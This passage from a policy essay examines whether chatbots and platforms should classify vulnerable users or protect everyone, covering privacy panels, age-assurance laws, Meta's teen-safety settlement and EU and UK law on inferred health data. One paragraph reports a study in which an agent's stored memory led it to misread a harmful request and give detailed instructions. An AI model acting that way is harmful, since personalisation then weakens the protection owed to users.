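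Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested a simpler tool with ten computer science students. When a student tried to send a message containing details such as names or addresses, a panel appeared and offered to remove or disguise those details. The students mostly concentrated on their tasks and showed little concern for privacy without the panel, but took more steps to protect information when they had it. The panel would detect Colin's address, but not the remarks from which a model could infer that he gambles.

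### Asking, responding and remembering

A chatbot can use personal information without storing it. It can ask Colin about his borrowing when its advice on a loan depends on the answer, or respond when he mentions losing money on the slots. In both cases he can see why the subject came up and correct a misunderstanding immediately. The experiments on disclosure mostly support these uses, since the models received the facts together with the question.

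A lasting profile saves Colin from repeating himself, but it also brings his information into conversations where it isn't relevant. If a chatbot stored the sentence about a mental health condition, the extra refusals that Yildirim found could occur in unrelated tasks. The profile may also outlast the problem, so Colin might stop gambling in June and in December still get answers written for a gambler.

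Stored memories can weaken protection too. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes an agent that remembered a user's interest in hiking, misread a harmful request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions. *PSG-Agent* (2025) instead combines a user's profile with monitoring across conversations to set safety rules for that person. This might catch a gradual decline that no single conversation reveals, but it requires continuous assessment, which users find hard to see or correct.

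### When one cautious answer is enough

For some questions, the chatbot needs no personal information. For example, it could advise anyone who uses a loan to pay off credit cards to close the cards afterwards. This would protect Colin and do little harm to other borrowers. The protocol for responding to distress may not need personal information either, since it worked almost as well without labels.

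Caution can harm users when it means refusing to answer or leaving out facts. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) uses the example of someone who asks how much of a sleeping drug would be dangerous. The answer is useful to most people but could endanger someone who is suicidal. Yet refusing everyone would fail a parent whose child has just swallowed some tablets. A chatbot could give every user the number of a poison helpline and ask whether anyone has taken the drug. The reply would be better evidence of immediate danger than a stored diagnosis.

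## Laws and settlements: classify users or protect them all

Some laws require companies to treat children differently, so a company may have to find out which users are children even if it would gladly give everyone the same cautious treatment. Other laws let a company skip this step by protecting everyone. A few words in a law can determine which approach a company takes.

### The Children's Code and Article 28

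Under Britain's Children's Code, an online service that children are likely to use must either establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risks or "apply the standards in this code to all your users instead". The standards include high privacy settings by default, with location tracking and most profiling switched off. The Information Commissioner's Office issued the code under data protection law and has expected services to follow it since September 2021.

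The second option, a universal default, needs no age check. A recipe app would lose little by adopting it, but a social network that earns its money by profiling people would lose a lot, so it will probably prefer to work out which users are children and keep profiling the adults.

For the most harmful material, British law requires sites to classify users by age. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, sites that carry pornography must use "highly effective" age checks, and Lueks and colleagues point out that a user's own statement that she is over 18 doesn't count. A site could protect everyone equally only by taking the pornography down.

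Article 28 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. It adds that this "shall not oblige" platforms to process additional personal data to assess whether a user is a minor. A platform must therefore protect children without having to identify them, and the simplest way to do that is to make the service safe for everybody. But the article doesn't forbid platforms from trying to identify minors. Its ban on advertising based on profiling also applies only where the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor, so a platform that doesn't know can keep using profiling to target ads.

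In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission leans further towards age checks. It encourages effective age assurance for high-risk services such as pornography and gambling, and for some features of social media. It also tells platforms to consider first whether a less far-reaching measure would protect minors well enough, and to choose the least intrusive of the methods that work about equally well. Lueks and colleagues conclude that age checks are now recommended, and perhaps politically expected, for these platforms, though still not an outright duty.

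They also describe an unsolved circular problem. Under EU data protection law, younger children may need a parent's consent to use an online service that relies on consent. An age-checking service is usually an online service too, so it may have to know a child's age before it can decide whether it is allowed to check that age.

### An age entered once, on the device

California's AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, relies on declaration. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027. As signed, it works like this:

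1. Whoever sets up the account on a phone, tablet or computer enters the user's age or date of birth. For a child, this should be a parent.
2. The operating system turns the answer into one of four bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. An app requests the band when the user downloads and opens it.
4. The law then treats the app's developer as knowing the user's age band. If the developer has clear and convincing information that the user's age is different, it must go by that information.

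The Act doesn't require proof of the declared age. For a young child, a parent declares the age, which makes this third-party declaration. It takes parents much less work than most parental controls because one answer reaches every app on the device. Apps receive only the age band, and nobody has to submit a selfie or an identity document.

A false answer also reaches every app. If a 12-year-old sets up her phone as an adult's, each app will treat her as an adult unless it has strong evidence that she isn't. Shared devices can cause the same error without anyone lying. If a father sets up the family tablet in his name, apps will apply his age band to his children too. When Newsom signed the bill, he asked lawmakers to deal with shared family accounts, and with profiles used on several devices, before the law took effect.

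### Chatbot duties to all users and to known minors

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both target chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, but as enacted they differ in whom they protect.

| Duty of the chatbot company | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Have a procedure for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | All users | All users |
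| Say that the chatbot isn't human | All users | Anyone whom it could reasonably mislead, and all known minors |
| Repeat this at least every three hours in a long conversation | All users | Known minors, with a suggestion to take a break |
| Take steps against sexually explicit images and suggestions | No such duty | Known minors |

The three-hour reminder takes up a few seconds of an adult's time, so New York's choice to require it for everyone is easy to defend, and companies can comply without knowing anyone's age. California requires it only for users the company "knows" are minors, so a 15-year-old who has given an adult birthday may never see it. A company that avoids learning ages could also end up with fewer duties than one that tries to find out. It is less clear whether a company "knows" a user is a minor when it has only an estimate, as OpenAI does when it predicts ages in ChatGPT.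 AB 1043 would settle some cases, because a chatbot app that received an age band below 18 would be treated as knowing that the user is a minor.

California's rule on sexual material is a better case for a group default, because applying it to everyone would take away something that adults may lawfully want.

The duty about suicide covers all users but still involves classification. New York's law requires reasonable efforts to detect a user's expressions of suicidal thoughts, so the company has to examine what people write. But it is classifying messages, and users have usually written them in plain words, so this is much closer to responding to a declaration than to keeping a score on each user.

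### What Meta agreed to

Meta's settlement with American states is much more detailed. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it on 26 August 2026. The approval ended the trial that had heard testimony about how few teenagers used Take Break. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) counts 47 states in the main agreement. Texas settled separately, while Florida and New Mexico stayed out. Meta will pay about $12 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if its rivals accept similar terms.

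The table combines accounts from Hunton, the American digital-rights group EFF (2026), and Open Canada's *Online Harms Should Not Be Reframed as User Choices*.

| Setting for users under 18 | At the start | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day, across Instagram and Facebook together | On | A parent |
| No access from midnight to 6am | On | A parent |
| No push notifications from 10pm to 7am or in school hours | On | A parent |
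| Hidden like counts | On | A parent |
| Block on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up | On | Nobody |
| A feed without personalised recommendations | Off | The teenager, or a supervising parent |
| No autoplay | Off | The teenager, or a supervising parent |

The daily limit excludes video and audio at least 22 minutes long, and the overnight block doesn't apply to messages. Both time rules last five years, and most of the other rules last ten. According to Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026), the feed option is due within four months and most of the other measures within six.

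A teenager who wants to relax one of the locked settings will have to link his account to a parent's, as under-16s on Instagram already must. The parent can then see how long he spends on the apps, whom he is connected to and who messages him. Instagram will also alert the parent if the teenager repeatedly searches for terms about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The alert could save a life, but a teenager who knows about it may stop searching, particularly if he fears that parent.

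Teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise their accounts keep the time limits, because nobody can lift them. They don't get the alerts, which need a parent to receive them, and must find the two opt-in settings themselves.

An independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and a committee of states, will check whether Meta keeps its promises. Bansal and Hendrix explain that the auditor can examine raw data and internal documents and report concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations aren't binding. The full reports seem to be confidential, and the public will get only summaries, so outsiders may not be able to see, for example, how many teenagers use the opt-in feed. A similar figure for Take a Break became public only through a trial.

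### Why these limits require age checks

Ortutay (2026) notes in *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* that Meta must first know who the children are. Within a year of the agreement taking effect, it has to apply at least one method of age assurance to every user in the participating states and sort them into under-13s, teenagers and adults. Under-13s lose their accounts. Going by the payment dates PPC Land reports, the agreement took effect on 27 August 2026, so Meta has until late August 2027.

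The need to classify users comes mostly from restricting who can change the settings. Meta could hide like counts and mute overnight notifications for every user, let anyone reverse this, and never ask for an age. But if a 15-year-old needs a parent's permission to change the settings and a 45-year-old doesn't, Meta has to tell them apart, which means checking everyone to protect a minority.

The agreement sets limits on one kind of error, in which Meta mistakes a teenager for an adult. The agreement's term for this is "false positive", though for the purpose of protecting teenagers it is a false negative.

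| Method | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial products, within one year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own technology, within one year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own technology, within two years | 5% | 10% |

These ceilings don't count teenagers who trick the check. New York's age-check rules are stricter, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. They count inconclusive results as errors and expect platforms to detect attempts at circumvention with 98% accuracy. Still, companies rarely accept any numerical limit. OpenAI has published no error rates for its age prediction. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta director who testified for the states, considers this part of the deal "reasonably good" because it includes goals and independent testing.

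EFF's most telling criticism is that nothing limits how often Meta can mistake adults for teenagers. Suppose a million users include 100,000 teenagers, half of them aged 13 to 15 and half 16 or 17. Under the two-year ceilings for its own technology, Meta could miss 7,500 of the teenagers. If it also misclassified 5% of the 900,000 adults, it would put 45,000 adults in teen accounts, about a third of everyone there. The ceilings encourage this error, since the easiest way to miss fewer teenagers is to treat more doubtful cases as teenagers.

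An adult in that position can appeal, though she may have to provide more information to succeed, and Meta must answer promptly and give a reason. Meta must also keep monitoring accounts it has classed as adult for behavior that suggests a teenager got past the check. If Meta suspects a user, that user can refuse a second check but will then get a teen account. New users whose age Meta hasn't assessed after 14 days are also treated as teens, although the agreement provides a separate set of protections for those who say they are adults.

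In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta promises to put teenagers in teen settings "even if they give us an adult birthday" and calls on app stores to supply verified ages. AB 1043 would supply only an unverified age that someone typed in.

Meta told the Associated Press that adults will be able to adopt versions of some teen controls, such as daily reminders, but not the teen settings as a whole. An adult who scrolls until three in the morning might welcome a block that he couldn't lift himself, and offering it on request would require no age check.

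### Critics on both sides

Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected in Fortune (2026) that the Meta settlement subjects all users to invasive age checks and limits what all children can see, whatever their individual needs. EFF fears that state attorneys general will use the settlement to press Meta into hiding posts about abortion or sexuality from teenagers. Meta already restricts the categories of content it agreed to restrict, but a state can now enforce those restrictions.

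Child-safety campaigners think the deal changes too little. Josh Golin of Fairplay wanted recommendation algorithms off by default for teenagers. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), the policy adviser Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat calls the opt-in feed a missed opportunity because few people change default settings. The records from Instagram and TikTok support her point about defaults. She also doubts that a feed in date order is the right alternative, because users dislike it. She would rather let them choose the subjects and people they see.

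Meta could satisfy some critics on both sides by removing endless scrolling or switching off autoplay for everyone, which would protect teenagers without checking anyone's age. Adults would also spend less time on its apps, which may be why the settlement leaves endless scrolling alone.

AEI, an American think tank, also lists the criticism that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. Meta accepted them voluntarily, which avoids the problem, but Ruane told Jackson it is unclear whether users who object have any legal way to challenge the deal. Court rulings on state laws with similar terms have been mixed.

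### How many teenagers the limits would affect

A research letter published in JAMA in November 2026 gives a first estimate of the effects. Dimitri Christakis and colleagues applied Meta's rules to app-use records collected between 2020 and 2025 from the Android phones of 1,803 American teenagers. The Korean newspaper report *청소년 SNS 이용 제한, 5개 플랫폼으로 확대해야*, from Segye Ilbo, gives the main results.

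| Rule | Meta's apps only | Five platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour daily limit | 7.7% of teenagers affected | 63.1% |
| Typical cut on days over the limit | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Block from midnight to 6am | 77.8% of users affected | 88.3% |

The other three platforms are TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Meta's apps took up only about a fifth of the teenagers' social media time, so few teenagers reached two hours on them. The overnight block affects far more people, though the figure may include many who only occasionally opened an app after midnight. The teenagers also used these apps nearly as much between 10pm and midnight, when the block doesn't apply, as in the six hours when it does.

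The estimate assumes that teenagers don't change their habits. Some will move to TikTok when Instagram locks them out, so the real reduction in screen time could be smaller. The records also miss iPhones and any second device. Parenting Patch's *Will Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Actually Protect Teens?* adds that two of the researchers behind the estimate have served as expert witnesses in social media lawsuits. Their conclusion that one company's limits won't do much doesn't obviously help either side, and Meta says the same.

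*TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) reported in late November that the rivals had not yet joined the deal. If they join, the overnight block will run from 10pm to 7am and the daily limit will become one hour for each app. Because the limit applies to each app separately, a teenager could spend five hours a day across the five apps without exceeding it, the same gap as in Sweden's deposit cap. The 63.1% seems to describe a single two-hour total across all five platforms, which the settlement doesn't provide for.

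### Inferred facts about health

For adults, more of the law concerns what companies may infer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data about health, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. A company may use such data only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. In *OT*, a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection covers facts that someone could deduce from other data. An official's declaration of interests could reveal his sexual orientation by naming his partner.

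Two later rulings apply the principle to situations closer to Colin's. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that the protection applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data, even if the customer might be buying it for someone else.

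On this reasoning, a score that marks Colin as a probable gambling addict is likely to be health data, and so is the same score for the nurse, who has no gambling problem. A betting company in the EU that relied on explicit consent would have to tell its customers about the scoring, which would then no longer be covert. A score for heavy spending is legally safer because it needn't imply an illness.

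Some silent checks may still be legal under the rulings. The GDPR allows national laws to make exceptions for a substantial public interest, and Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has one for protecting adults whose illness or disability makes them less able to look after their finances. It can apply without consent, for instance when asking for consent would undermine the protection. British courts can also consider these recent European rulings but don't have to follow them.

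### Exploiting vulnerability

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" if this distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the distortion is unintended, so a company can't escape it just by showing that it meant no harm.

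Suppose a betting company's software learns that customers with failed card payments respond well to bonus offers at one in the morning, and begins to send them more. Nobody at the company has labelled these customers as vulnerable, but the software may be exploiting their debts. It is uncertain whether the Act's ban would cover this. The Act gives extreme poverty as its example of an economic situation and doesn't name addiction, though a severe addiction might count as a disability. The company could avoid the question by not sending anyone offers at that hour.

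### A problem gambler's consent

An English case raises the question of whether someone like Colin can agree to such offers at all. In *RTM v Bonne Terre* (2025), a recovering gambling addict sued the companies behind Sky Bet. They had used cookies to collect data about him, profiled him and sent him targeted marketing while his gambling was out of control. The companies argued that he had consented.

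Mrs Justice Collins Rice, in the High Court, found that he hadn't consented in the way data protection law requires. She considered whether he had in fact agreed, how freely, and what evidence the companies had of it. His addiction had affected his choices about consent, and his consent fell short of the standard, so the marketing and the profiling used for it were unlawful. Her decision didn't depend on whether the companies knew, or should have known, that he was a problem gambler.

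This last point is the most open to challenge, because it means two customers can click the same button and only one gives valid consent, for reasons the company can't see. An appeal court might prefer a test based on what the company told its customers and how it asked them. A first-instance judgment about one man's circumstances also has limited authority over other cases. But a test based only on the click would give the least protection to the people whose judgement was most impaired.

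If the ruling is right, a betting company can either try to work out which customers are too ill to consent, which means more profiling and probably the use of health data, or stop sending targeted offers altogether. If it stops, it doesn't need to get Colin's consent or assess his state of mind.
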